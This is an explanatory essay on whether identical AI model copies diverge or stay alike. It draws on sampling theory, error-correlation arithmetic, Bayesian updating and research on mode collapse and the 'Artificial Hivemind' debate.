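# Whether Different Contexts, Memories and Assignments Make Identical AI Copies Diverse

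## What copies of a model share and what can differ

A large language model is a program that continues text. Training fixes its weights, a very long list of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Once training ends, a company can load the same weights onto many machines and run thousands of copies at once, each on its own task. Forecasts of automated research often rely on this. Some people expect the copies to diverge as each builds up its own assignments and notes, while others expect the shared weights to keep them making the same assumptions and mistakes. Ten thousand copies might work like a research community if they do diverge, but otherwise they are closer to one researcher who can do ten thousand tasks at once and has no colleague to notice errors.

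### How a copy produces an answer

A copy reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Lecture slides from Bryn Mawr College (2025) describe two steps for writing each token. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, given all the text so far, and then samples one token from those probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats both steps until the answer is complete.

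All the text in front of a copy at that moment makes up its context: instructions, documents, the conversation, the copy's own notes. The random number that decides which token comes out is the seed. For a whole answer y, this gives

y ~ p(y | weights, context, seed)

where "~" stands for a draw from the probabilities on the right. The notation is slightly loose, because on an ideal machine the weights, the context and the seed would together settle y and leave nothing to chance. It works best as a checklist. If two copies give different answers, something to the right of the bar must have differed.

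Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that answers to the same prompt vary even at temperature 0, a setting that always takes the most probable token. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) attributes most of this variation to batching. A server may process a request together with other users' requests, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because of rounding, the total depends slightly on that order. Rounding is therefore another source of chance, alongside the seed.

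How much a seed can change a copy's output depends on the probabilities that the weights and the context produce. Suppose many copies must prove the same theorem, and 60% of the probability goes to openings that lead to a proof by contradiction and 40% to openings that lead to induction. Two copies with different seeds can then draw different early tokens and write different proofs, since every later token depends on the earlier ones. If contradiction gets 99.9% of the probability, a thousand copies will produce about one induction proof.

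### What can vary between copies

Apart from the seed, copies of one model can differ only in what reaches their contexts. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) suggests comparing the complete configuration of an AI agent: its model, instructions, memory, tools, interaction history and harness (the ordinary software that feeds text to the model and carries out its actions). Most of these reach the model as text. The instructions may include a persona, which tells the copy to act as a certain kind of person or expert. An assignment sets the copy's task or research direction, and documents supply facts that other copies may not have. Memory consists of notes that a copy keeps from its past and rereads later. A tool such as a search engine affects the rest of the answer through the results it adds to the context.

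Only fine-tuning, which means training a base model further on new material, changes the weights. It produces a fine-tuned descendant rather than a copy. A prompt does not change the weights, however long it is. A context can give a copy facts that were absent from its training, but the copy still processes those facts with the same weights as every other copy.

### Four things that go by the name of diversity

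A claim that copies are diverse can mean any of these:

- They use different wording.
- They come up with different ideas or use different methods.
- They reach different conclusions.
- Their errors do not coincide, so that where one copy goes wrong another tends to be right.

Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the next. For example, separately generated texts can all express the same idea. In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) separate variety among valid answers from mere variation in style. When they asked models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes, the models gave only Euclid's classical proof, although at least 200 proofs are known.

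Copies can also differ in wording, method and conclusion and still make the same mistake. Say a school district asks three copies whether a tutoring programme raised test scores. One copy fits a regression, another pairs tutored pupils with similar untutored ones, and the third compares scores before and after. Their reports are worded differently and give gains of 4, 6 and 9 points. But all three leave out the pupils with no final score, most of whom had fallen behind during the programme and quit. The true gain is zero, but averaging the three figures gives a bit over 6, and a fourth copy that left out the same pupils would make the district more confident in the wrong answer.

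Human programmers working independently can also make the same mistake, even when they use different algorithms. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had 27 students at two universities independently write the same missile-defence program. The program had to decide whether three radar points lie on a straight line. One way to do this is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Because the students' algorithms differed, this omission made one program fail 231 times in a million tests and another only 37 times. The first program also failed every test that the second one failed.

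Programs written by language models can also look different but fail in the same way. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, collected solutions to 224 programming problems from twelve models. About two thirds of the pairs of solutions failed on the same tests significantly more often than expected by chance. When the researchers read the faulty code, they found that even programs with different patterns of failure often had the same underlying fault. Tieman and Markou compared 38 models and found that the pairs whose open-ended answers differed most in meaning shared wrong answers on other tests about as much as the most similar pairs did (0.139 against 0.141, on a scale where 0 is chance).

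The kind of diversity a research organisation needs depends on the job. Different ideas matter most when copies search for something that a test can confirm. Copies that review each other's work need to not make the same errors, because a reviewer that shares the author's weaknesses adds little.

### Measuring the spread of ideas

Entropy measures, in bits, how evenly answers or ideas spread over the available kinds:

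H = −Σ p log2 p

Here p is the share of answers that fall into a kind, and the sum runs over all the kinds. If every answer is of one kind, H is 0. Two equally common kinds give 1 bit, three give 1.58 and four give 2. H can be much lower when the shares are uneven. Four kinds at 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give only 0.24 bits. Raising 2 to the power H gives the equivalent number of equally common kinds, which is about 1.2 in the last example.

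The weak point is that someone has to decide what counts as a kind, and that choice can move the entropy from one extreme to the other. For example, ten proofs of Euclid's theorem might all be worded differently. If each distinct text counts as its own kind, the entropy is 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten answers. If the proofs are sorted by strategy and all ten use Euclid's, the entropy is 0.

### Measuring shared errors

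Error correlation, written r, captures how far two copies tend to be wrong on the same questions, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). For two copies that are each wrong on a share q of the questions,

r = (share where both are wrong − q²) / (q(1 − q))

Suppose two copies of a model each answer 20% of questions wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 4% of the questions. If both are wrong on 12%, the correlation between their errors, r, is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.5. If r is 0.1, both are wrong on 5.6%.

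From r one can work out how many independent copies a group is worth. Let each of n copies make an error with variance σ², and let every pair of errors have correlation r. The variance of a sum is the sum of the n variances plus a covariance of rσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average error:

(nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²) / n² = (σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of m independent copies would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

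m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, m approaches 1/r but never exceeds it, because averaging over more copies reduces the error specific to each copy but not the error they share.

| Number of copies | Worth at r = 0.1 | Worth at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 1.998 |
| No limit | 10 | 2 |

Even with a correlation of only 0.1, an unlimited number of copies is equivalent to at most ten independent ones. This result is much older than language models, and survey statisticians apply it to people from the same household. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, found that the bounds for dependent information sources "tend to be remarkably low".

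However, as Bay and Yearick (2026) point out in *When More Sampling Hurts*, the formula is exact for averages but does not give the chance that at least one copy succeeds. If a model sometimes solves a problem, that chance keeps rising with more attempts, although correlation slows the rise. A hundred copies with r = 0.5 may therefore be poor at choosing an answer by vote but still decent at finding the right one, provided that something can recognise it.

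### Why a correlation needs a comparison group

Copies with separate seeds answer any single question independently, but their errors are correlated across questions. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning*, explain that the answers share the model's competence on each problem. Bay and Yearick write the correlation, r, as the variance of the model's success rate from question to question, divided by s(1 − s), where s is the average success rate. Suppose a model gets half of the questions right 90% of the time and the other half right 10% of the time. Then s is 0.5, the variance is 0.16, and r is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64. By the formula, any number of copies is equivalent to at most 1/r, or about 1.6, independent ones.

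That calculation doesn't show that copies' errors correlate because of their weights. Perhaps half of the questions are just hard. If another model or a group of graduate students struggled with the same questions to the same degree, their errors would also correlate with a copy's at 0.64, and replacing copies with them would gain nothing. A blind spot is an error or omission that copies share because it comes from their weights, so establishing one requires evidence that others avoid it when facing the same questions.

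Programs written by different people also fail on the same tests. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, more than one program failed on 1,255 of the million tests, far more than if the failures had been independent, and the common faults they identified all involved programs from both universities. The students also gave strikingly similar answers when asked which parts had been hardest. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents running a range of models. They counted 429 tests on which programs failed together, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent, and traced many of these to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Neither experiment used a group made up entirely of copies of one model.

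Still, people's judgments seem to be more independent than models'. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge relations between sentences. On three datasets, the nine models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5 independent judges, compared with 4.0 to 5.8 for panels of ten human labels per item. The human figure is rough because Kohli drew the labels from a pool and did not follow individual annotators. To control for difficulty, Kohli also grouped the items by how much people disagreed about them. On the main dataset, this explained only 7% of the model panel's shortfall in accuracy, or 13.5% with finer groups. However, this control only covers difficulty for people, and some questions may be hard only for models. The contrast is larger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three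 models from different companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

A comparison with people shows what an organisation loses by using models at all, so the effect of using one model many times should be measured against using other models. That gap is narrower. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a test of 21 AI judges, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, while Kohli found only about 0.44 against 0.39. Nogueira and colleagues did compare programs from a single model, taking a majority vote among three programs at a time. When all three came from one model, the vote achieved 27% of the reliability gain that independent programs would have given, compared with 44% when they came from at least two models.

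*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong. If that pattern holds as models improve, the gap between copies and teams of different models could close because the different models have become more alike, even if the copies have become no more diverse.

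## The argument that copies drift apart and the argument that they stay alike

Both arguments predate today's language models. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) imagined "uploads", computer models of individual human brains that a machine could run and copy like other software. A new copy would be identical to its original at first, then diverge from it as their experiences differed. People would make copies to learn any trade that paid well enough to cover the cost of learning it. But Hanson also thought a large family of copies might lack diversity of thought, which would hurt them in creative trades. He thought uniformity might even help in contract law, because many standardised workers could more easily build a reputation.

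### The case for drift

*How large of an army could you make with the first ‘human-level’ AGIs?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that the hardware used to train a human-level AI in 2050 could run about a million copies of it, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Together, they would do about 270,000 years of human work per day, compared with 547 years for the 200,000 people the post assumed were working on AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, expects the computing clusters projected for about 2027 to run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed.

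A commenter on the LessWrong post doubted that so many copies would add much creativity. The reply gave three reasons for less concern. Even a million copies of one person could get a lot done. A model trained on text from billions of people might also have many of their ways of thinking latent in it. And copies that could write to a memory and reread it could learn from separate data and problems, and so bring different perspectives to the group.

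The first reason is about the amount of labour. The other two give an argument for drift, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A copy's answers depend on its context as well as its weights.
2. Copies with separate assignments build up separate contexts.
3. One set of weights contains many ways of thinking, and different contexts bring out different ones.
4. So copies that work apart will come to think differently enough to benefit from each other's views.

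The first premise is hard to dispute. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) calls this effect a belief shift and defines it as a change in what a model states or does after it has accumulated context, whether through deliberate persuasion or through reading and research. The second premise depends on how an organisation uses its copies. Most of the disagreement is about the third, which appears only as a possibility in the LessWrong reply.

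In one thought experiment, a computer could run a thousand copies of the mathematician John von Neumann at the age of 25. In an online debate about such copies, a sceptic objected that identical von Neumanns wouldn't be very useful until they had retrained, which takes time and money. The other participant replied that one copy could spend a few months learning chemical engineering while a second learned accounting and a third learned industrial automation, and then they could plan a chemical factory together. The sceptic agreed that most copies should specialise, so the two disagreed mainly about the cost and delay of retraining.

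The defender of the copies made two further remarks that weaken the example as a case for diversity. The first was that a single copy who learned all these subjects in turn would probably do better than the team. If so, specialisation saves time, but the copies gain nothing from seeing things differently. Second, for subjects in which von Neumann had no talent, the defender suggested training new AIs from scratch with slightly different settings, but doubted that this would matter much. Without such new AIs, a thousand specialists would all keep the original's weaknesses.

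*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) extends the upload scenario to a whole economy of brain emulations, or "ems". A new em has exactly the memories and mental habits of its original, but its experiences differ from then on. Newly copied teams quickly develop their own cultures. However, the economics of this world also limit drift. It is cheapest to train one em for a job and then copy it many times, so workers in the same job may share their professional training as well as their original mind. Copies made at the start of a working day and retired or ended by its close do most of the work. Many of their tasks take about an hour of subjective time, so these copies have little time to develop different ways of thinking.

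Both examples also fit language models imperfectly. Learning accounting changes the brain of a person or an em, but a copy of a language model that fills its memory with accounting notes keeps the weights it started with. Von Neumann's copies and Hanson's ems are therefore closer to fine-tuned descendants than to copies with the same weights, so they show less about what separate contexts alone can do.

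### The case for sameness

The commenter on LessWrong argued that each person learns from a tiny and unique part of the material available, whereas copies of an AI have all learned from the same training data. The commenter therefore expected the copies to think very much alike, and to be no more creative together than one AI with more bandwidth.

Whether copies drift apart only matters if research benefits from people who think differently. The philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that it does, and that the benefits would carry over to AI. One benefit is a broader search. Hard problems have many approaches that look promising but lead nowhere, and a researcher with different methods may be able to continue where a colleague got stuck. Diverse groups also take longer to settle on an answer, which leaves more time to test unpopular hypotheses.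 Finally, a group can have cautious members who keep its claims reliable and bold members who try unlikely ideas, while one researcher would find it hard to be both.

Their example of the second benefit is the long dispute over peptic ulcers. Some researchers attributed ulcers to excess stomach acid and others to bacteria. Early studies favoured acid, and an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule bacteria out. Research on bacteria almost stopped, but a few dissenters carried on and eventually found decisive evidence that they were right. Singer and Garzino Demo suggest that the bacterial hypothesis might have disappeared entirely in a more uniform community.

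Asking a model to criticise its own work is a weak substitute for a second researcher, because the criticism comes from the same probabilities that produced the error. If the training data contained nothing about a certain chemical interaction, a copy acting as critic will generally lack that information too.

Put together, these points give the opposing argument:

1. A research community finds new ideas and catches mistakes largely because its members start with different knowledge and habits.
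2. Copies get their starting knowledge and habits from the same weights.
3. Separate contexts do not change the weights, and each copy uses those weights to interpret whatever it reads.
4. So copies keep the same gaps and preferences, and a large number of them adds much less than an equal number of different researchers.

Copies add less to research the more often they repeat each other's work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that doubling all the inputs to a factory at least doubles its output, because it can do the same thing twice. Doubling the inputs to research may not double its output, because a second team that writes the same paper adds almost nothing. Trammell, an economist at the research institute Epoch AI, says that the biases of current models are highly correlated across copies.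 He suggests that a hundred copies as clever as Einstein might have made slower progress in quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr, who thought differently from each other.

Neither Trammell nor the two philosophers think that AI teams have to be uniform. Trammell expects fine-tuning and continual learning (training that goes on while a model is in use) to eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones. He also sees an advantage in sameness, since copies that begin with identical weights and contexts can share results without years of education. Amodei likewise imagines groups of copies fine-tuned for particular tasks. Yet he warns in the same essay that AI companies use similar training methods, whose failures may be correlated, and that all systems may be built from a few base models. His warning is about dangerous behaviour, but scientific mistakes could be correlated for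 the same reasons.

Singer and Garzino Demo concede more to the other side. They accept random sampling as a simple source of diversity and think prompts can do better. If one copy analyses a social crisis as a neoclassical economist and another as a political theorist, the first will attend to incentives and the second to power and history. They write that such a team gets the benefits of diversity without a second model. This is hard to reconcile with their remark about self-criticism unless we separate finding ideas from checking them. A prompt might well lead a copy to unusual ideas, but it can't supply a chemistry fact that is missing from both the weights and the prompt.

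### One model for both arguments

Bayes' rule describes how someone should change their mind in response to evidence, and it has room for both arguments. In terms of odds, it is

new odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Statisticians call the starting odds the prior.

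Suppose two copies are investigating whether a bacterium causes some disease. Their training leads both to give the hypothesis a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Copy A examines tissue samples and finds the bacterium in most patients, a result 27 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Copy B reads about a trial in which antibiotics helped few patients, a result three times as likely if the hypothesis is false as if it is true.

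| | Evidence | New odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both copies at the start | none | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| Copy A | 27 to 1 in favour | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Copy B | 3 to 1 against | 1 to 27 | about 4% |
| Both after pooling | 9 to 1 in favour | 1 to 1 | 50% |

The copies now disagree sharply, although they have the same weights and neither has made a mistake. They might also run different experiments as a result. This is the simplest form of the argument that copies drift apart. But once the copies pool their evidence, they agree again, at 50%. (Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the tissue samples and the trial are independent evidence, given whether the hypothesis is true or false.) They have to exchange the evidence itself, because averaging their two probabilities would give only 39%.

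The argument for sameness concerns the other parts of the calculation, starting with the prior. No evidence can raise odds that start at zero, and a model that has never formed a hypothesis is in much the same position. Evidence can overcome a very low prior. At starting odds of one to a million, four independent pieces of evidence as strong as Copy A's would raise the probability to about 35%, and a fifth would raise it to 93%. But if copies choose their own experiments and all consider the bacterium a waste of time, none of them will look for that evidence. An outside assignment could solve this problem without changing the prior.

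A shared prior also makes agreement between copies easy to misread. If ten copies have seen no evidence and all report odds of 1 to 9, the last nine reports add nothing to the first. A manager who treats the reports as independent findings and multiplies the odds together will wrongly conclude that the odds are about 1 to 3.5 billion.

Mistakes in the likelihood ratio are worse than mistakes in the prior, because more evidence gradually corrects a bad prior but compounds a bad reading. Two copies with the same weights and otherwise similar contexts will read a given piece of evidence the same way. Suppose the model treats a positive result on a certain blood test as 3 to 1 in favour of the hypothesis, when the test is worthless. Three copies each see one positive result from a different hospital, and each moves from 10% to 25%. Pooling their separate data only makes the group more confident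 in the error, raising its estimate to 75% when the right answer is still 10%. Five copies would reach 96%.

### Where real models depart from Bayes' rule

Language models do something that resembles this calculation when they learn from examples in their context, an ability known as in-context learning. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a model as having a set of concepts from its training, each with a starting probability that the context then raises or lowers. They use Bayes' rule in logarithms, so that evidence adds up:

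log new odds = log starting odds + log likelihood ratio

On one account, context can make an unlikely concept dominant in a model, but only if the model learned that concept in training. The account's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, on tasks where examples gradually led it to take on a persona. This fits the argument that different contexts can bring out latent ways of thinking in identical copies, but it also limits how far the copies can drift. It remains unclear how tight that limit is, because models can even learn an unfamiliar language from material in their context.

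In practice, each further example of the same kind adds less evidence than the one before. The total evidence from N examples grows roughly as N raised to the power 1 − α, where the researchers fit α to the model's behaviour. If α were 0.5, a hundred examples would provide only ten times as much evidence as one.

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a simpler problem, predicting flips of a biased coin. The models started with poor priors but updated them broadly as Bayes' rule requires, and the priors caused most of the remaining errors. This fits the argument that copies stay alike fairly well, because copies would share those priors. But seeing a record of actual flips influenced the models more than being told the coin's bias explicitly. If that carries over to research, a copy's accumulated results could change its thinking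 more than its role description does.

Other departures from Bayes' theorem would keep copies closer together than ideal updating would. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that all the models it tested changed their beliefs too little, although larger models followed the theorem more closely. If Copies A and B moved only half as far on the logarithmic scale, they would end at 37% and 6% instead of 75% and 4%. *Martingale Score* (2025) describes belief entrenchment, in which a reasoner tends to move further towards its existing view whatever the evidence. A Bayesian cannot predict the direction of its next update, since it would already have accounted for any predictable change. Copies that start with the same leaning would tend to become entrenched on the same side.

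In biochemical search problems, however, *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found the opposite. Models chose batches of candidates to test, and the researchers tracked the models' beliefs through their written reasoning and their choices. The first results overwrote most of the models' prior beliefs. Copies that react this strongly would drift apart quickly if their first experiments gave different results, but much of the difference would be due to luck, and an organisation might mistake it for a healthy range of opinion.

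The timing and order of evidence can matter too. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' updates became smaller and less Bayesian in later rounds of strategic games, which would give early experience more influence than it deserves. *Position* (2026), a paper on coordinating AI agents, discusses tests in which models' predictions depended on the order of observations when order should have made no difference. Two copies could therefore read the same papers in different orders and reach different conclusions. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that such results led some researchers to conclude that language models are not Bayesian in general. *Position* is more cautious and suggests that the results conflict because models' behavior depends on their training data and the wording of prompts.

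Bayes' rule can't predict how far a particular group of copies will drift apart, but it helps distinguish disagreements caused by different evidence, which a team can use, from those caused by luck or the order in which the copies read the material.

### Claims that experiments can test

The two sides make different predictions about at least four things:

- Whether separate work affects how copies approach new problems. Take one copy that has spent months on chemistry and another that has spent them on accounting, and give both a problem in economics that their notes don't cover. If drift is more than a difference in information, they should tend to use different methods. The sameness argument predicts that both will fall back on the model's usual one.
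- Whether contexts bring out ideas that the model otherwise almost never produces. The contexts must not contain the ideas themselves. As researchers try more contexts, the drift side expects new kinds of idea to keep appearing, while the other side expects the supply to run out early.
- Whether copies with different histories make different mistakes. Researchers could give them the same questions and the same flawed studies, and then compare their error correlation with that of copies with no history and of different models. On the drift view it should fall towards the level for different models.
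- Whether more copies keep producing more progress. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed research problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a set period. A group of different but equally capable models would be needed for comparison, since any large team may run into problems of coordination. If sameness is what holds copies back, their progress should level off sooner than that of the mixed group, even when every copy has its own assignment.

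## Repeated sampling from the same prompt

The simplest way to get different work from identical copies is to give them all the same prompt and change only the seed. Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question, with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. The expected number of distinct answers in n draws is the sum of each answer's chance of turning up at least once:

Σ (1 − (1 − p)^n)

For ten draws this comes to 1.00 + 0.61 + 0.10, or about 1.7. Ten copies will usually produce the favourite answer and perhaps one other. A thousand copies will almost certainly produce all three, but about 900 will give the favourite. If there is a fourth answer with a one-in-a-million probability, a thousand copies have only a 0.1% chance of producing it.

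### What temperature changes

Temperature, written T, is a setting that makes sampling more or less random. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new p = p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

| Temperature | Probabilities of the three answers | Distinct answers in ten draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99%, 1%, 0.01% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 90%, 9%, 1% | 1.7 |
| 2 | 70%, 22%, 7% | 2.5 |
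| No limit | 33%, 33%, 33% | 2.9 |

Raising the temperature can make a rare answer more common, but at any finite temperature the answers stay ranked in the same order of probability, and an answer with zero probability stays at zero.

The table leaves out bad answers. Temperature acts on each token, and a model's vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense at a given point. Suppose that at T = 1 a thousand nonsensical tokens share 1% of the probability, and three sensible ones split the other 99% in the same proportions as before. At T = 2 the nonsensical tokens together get about 70%, although each one is still unlikely.

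Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, found this pattern in real models. Probability was heavily concentrated on a few valid tokens, and the long tail mixed valid and invalid tokens, so no cut-off could keep all the valid ones and drop all the invalid ones. Larger models did only slightly better. Under simplifying assumptions, they also proved that the losses multiply over a text. If nearly all outputs must be valid, each point where the text could validly continue in more than one way cuts the share of valid outputs that the model effectively uses by about half or more, leaving at most about one in a thousand after ten such points.

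Sampling can recover some of this variety when the number of valid options is known. When researchers asked a small Llama model to name a random US state and kept exactly as many top-ranked tokens as there were valid ones, the model could spread its answers evenly over the states without mistakes. The same cutoff can't be set for a task like beginning a research plan, because nobody knows how many valid options there are.

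Higher temperature may also change the wording without changing the idea. Kirsten and colleagues used different temperatures when asking Gemini 3 for a story about a well-known chemist. Their example stories from temperatures of 1 and 1.5 differ in framing and prose, but both are about Antoine Lavoisier. The number of different people named hardly changed between temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5.

### Why training narrows the spread

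Mode collapse is a model's habit of giving a few favourite answers where many would be acceptable. One cause is preference training, in which people compare or rate answers and the company trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favour familiar, predictable text, so this training rewards typical answers even when they are no better than unusual ones. They write the reward as

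reward = true quality + α × log(base probability)

where the base probability is the one that the model gave the answer before this training. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. They then checked whether the raters had found the more probable answer more helpful. They had: α came out at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

Preference training usually also includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. The best solution to the combined problem is

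new probability ∝ (base probability)^γ × exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The last factor is the same for all equally good answers, so only the power γ changes their relative probabilities. Since α is positive, γ is greater than 1, which has the same effect on these answers as lowering the temperature to 1/γ. For example, if the base model gives three equally good answers 50%, 30% and 20%, and α is four times β, then γ is 5 and the new probabilities are about 92%, 7% and 1%. Raising the temperature afterwards does not simply undo this, because the formula applies to whole answers, while temperature applies to single tokens, including nonsensical ones.

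*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that more preference data would not remove the bias either, because the bias is in people's preferences themselves, not in errors in measuring them.

Preference training explains only part of the loss of diversity. Zhang and colleagues tested one model, Tulu-3, at successive stages of its training by having it continue poems. They measured diversity as 1 minus the average similarity between the continuations' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Similarity is near 1 for texts with similar meanings and near 0 for unrelated texts. Diversity fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after training on example answers and 10.8% after preference training, so the larger drop came before preference training began. That earlier drop may be avoidable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse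 and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that training on examples could raise or lower diversity, depending on the model and the data, and that some models were too diverse to begin with.

Verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues' proposed remedy, changes only the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each, rather than for one joke. The most typical reply is then a varied set of jokes instead of the single most typical joke. On the poems, this kept Tulu-3's diversity at around 30% after preference training. In creative writing generally, it made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as direct requests did.

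It is less clear that asking for probabilities matters. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for a list of all the answers, or worse. Human ratings collected by Zhang and colleagues suggest the effect depends on the task. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of jokes scored 1.83 with direct requests, 2.93 with a plain list and 3.01 with a list that included probabilities, so the list accounts for nearly all of the gain. For poems the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39, so the probabilities added more than the list did.

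### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its critics

The best-known measurements of repetition come from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, such as a request for a motto or a short essay. They ran more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail, sampling 50 answers per request from each. They set the temperature to 1 and top-p to 0.9. This top-p setting keeps the most probable tokens until they add up to 90% and discards the rest. It therefore removes many of the rare options, although Jiang and colleagues describe the settings as highly random. For example, if three candidates for the next token had probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, only the first would remain.

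When one model answered the same request 50 times, the answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The share was still 61.2% at a temperature of 2 with min-p, a filter that drops tokens far less probable than the most probable one. Answers were not much more varied for requests that people thought had more than 20 reasonable answers (average similarity of 0.800, against 0.837 for the others).

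Paraphrasing the request made the answers only slightly less similar. For 30 of the requests, Jiang and colleagues had a model write four paraphrases, then collected 20 answers to each version from 42 models. The average similarity was 0.821 between answers to the same wording and 0.781 between answers to different wordings. If a manager gives every copy the same task in slightly different words, the copies will do almost the same thing.

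Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the interpretation of these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, starting with the original paper's most famous example. Jiang and colleagues had asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, plotted the answers in two dimensions, and seen two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues repeated this with 15 newer models and 12 topics. The two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the embeddings. Three clustering methods applied to the full embeddings all found more than two groups, but their counts ranged from 4 to 52 per topic, so no particular count is very reliable.

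In a more direct test, a language model read each answer and recorded what the answer compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and the weaver in 13.6%, which made the weaver less common than a sculptor or a pickpocket. In answers from 43 of the original models, the river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in 3.3%. The answers therefore had one dominant idea and many rare ones, rather than the two clusters described, but that is hardly more diverse. Much of the remaining variety also came from answers that offered several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that settled on one, the river's share was 85.1%, and the effective number of equally common ideas was 1.86. Time was among the least diverse of the 12 topics, though, so it was an unusually favourable example for showing a lack of diversity.

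Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the baseline used for the similarity scores. Jiang and colleagues compared their figures with those for random pairs of answers, which score between 0.1 and 0.2 because they mostly answer different requests. A fairer comparison is between answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 when a language model sorted the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering method did. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, so a score at that level does not prove that two answers share an idea. But the 61.2% that Jiang and colleagues found is still two to three times as high, so part of the effect remains under the stricter comparison.

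The last dispute is over how to increase diversity. Schaeffer and colleagues quote *Artificial Hivemind* as concluding, from the failure of min-p, that solutions are needed in training. They reply that no one has shown that min-p increases diversity, so its failure is not evidence about other methods. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is milder. It treats sampling methods and training as parts of one solution, and says that the random pairs are not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried five new prompts that asked for creativity, for an unexpected source of inspiration, or for something other than what most models would write. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. All five raised diversity on most measures. With the poet prompt, the number of independent directions in which one model's answers varied rose from 17.4 to 28.9 on average.

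This doesn't contradict the result on paraphrases, because these prompts, unlike the paraphrases, asked for something different. It is less certain that the prompts produced new ideas. Under the strongest of them, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be sorted by idea. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of answers that fitted no single idea roughly doubled. The researchers also did not check whether the answers were good.

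The basic finding that models repeat themselves still holds after both papers. Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced it in newer models, with an average similarity of 0.805 within a model. Neither paper shows that models repeat themselves more than people would, because neither has reliable human answers to the same requests. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with human participants but suspected that AI wrote most of the submissions. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a crowd of human writers might do so nearly as often as the models. The lack of a human comparison matters less to an organisation running a thousand copies than it does for claims about human culture. If 85% of the copies propose the same idea, the organisation has few ideas to work with, even if people would have repeated themselves just as much.

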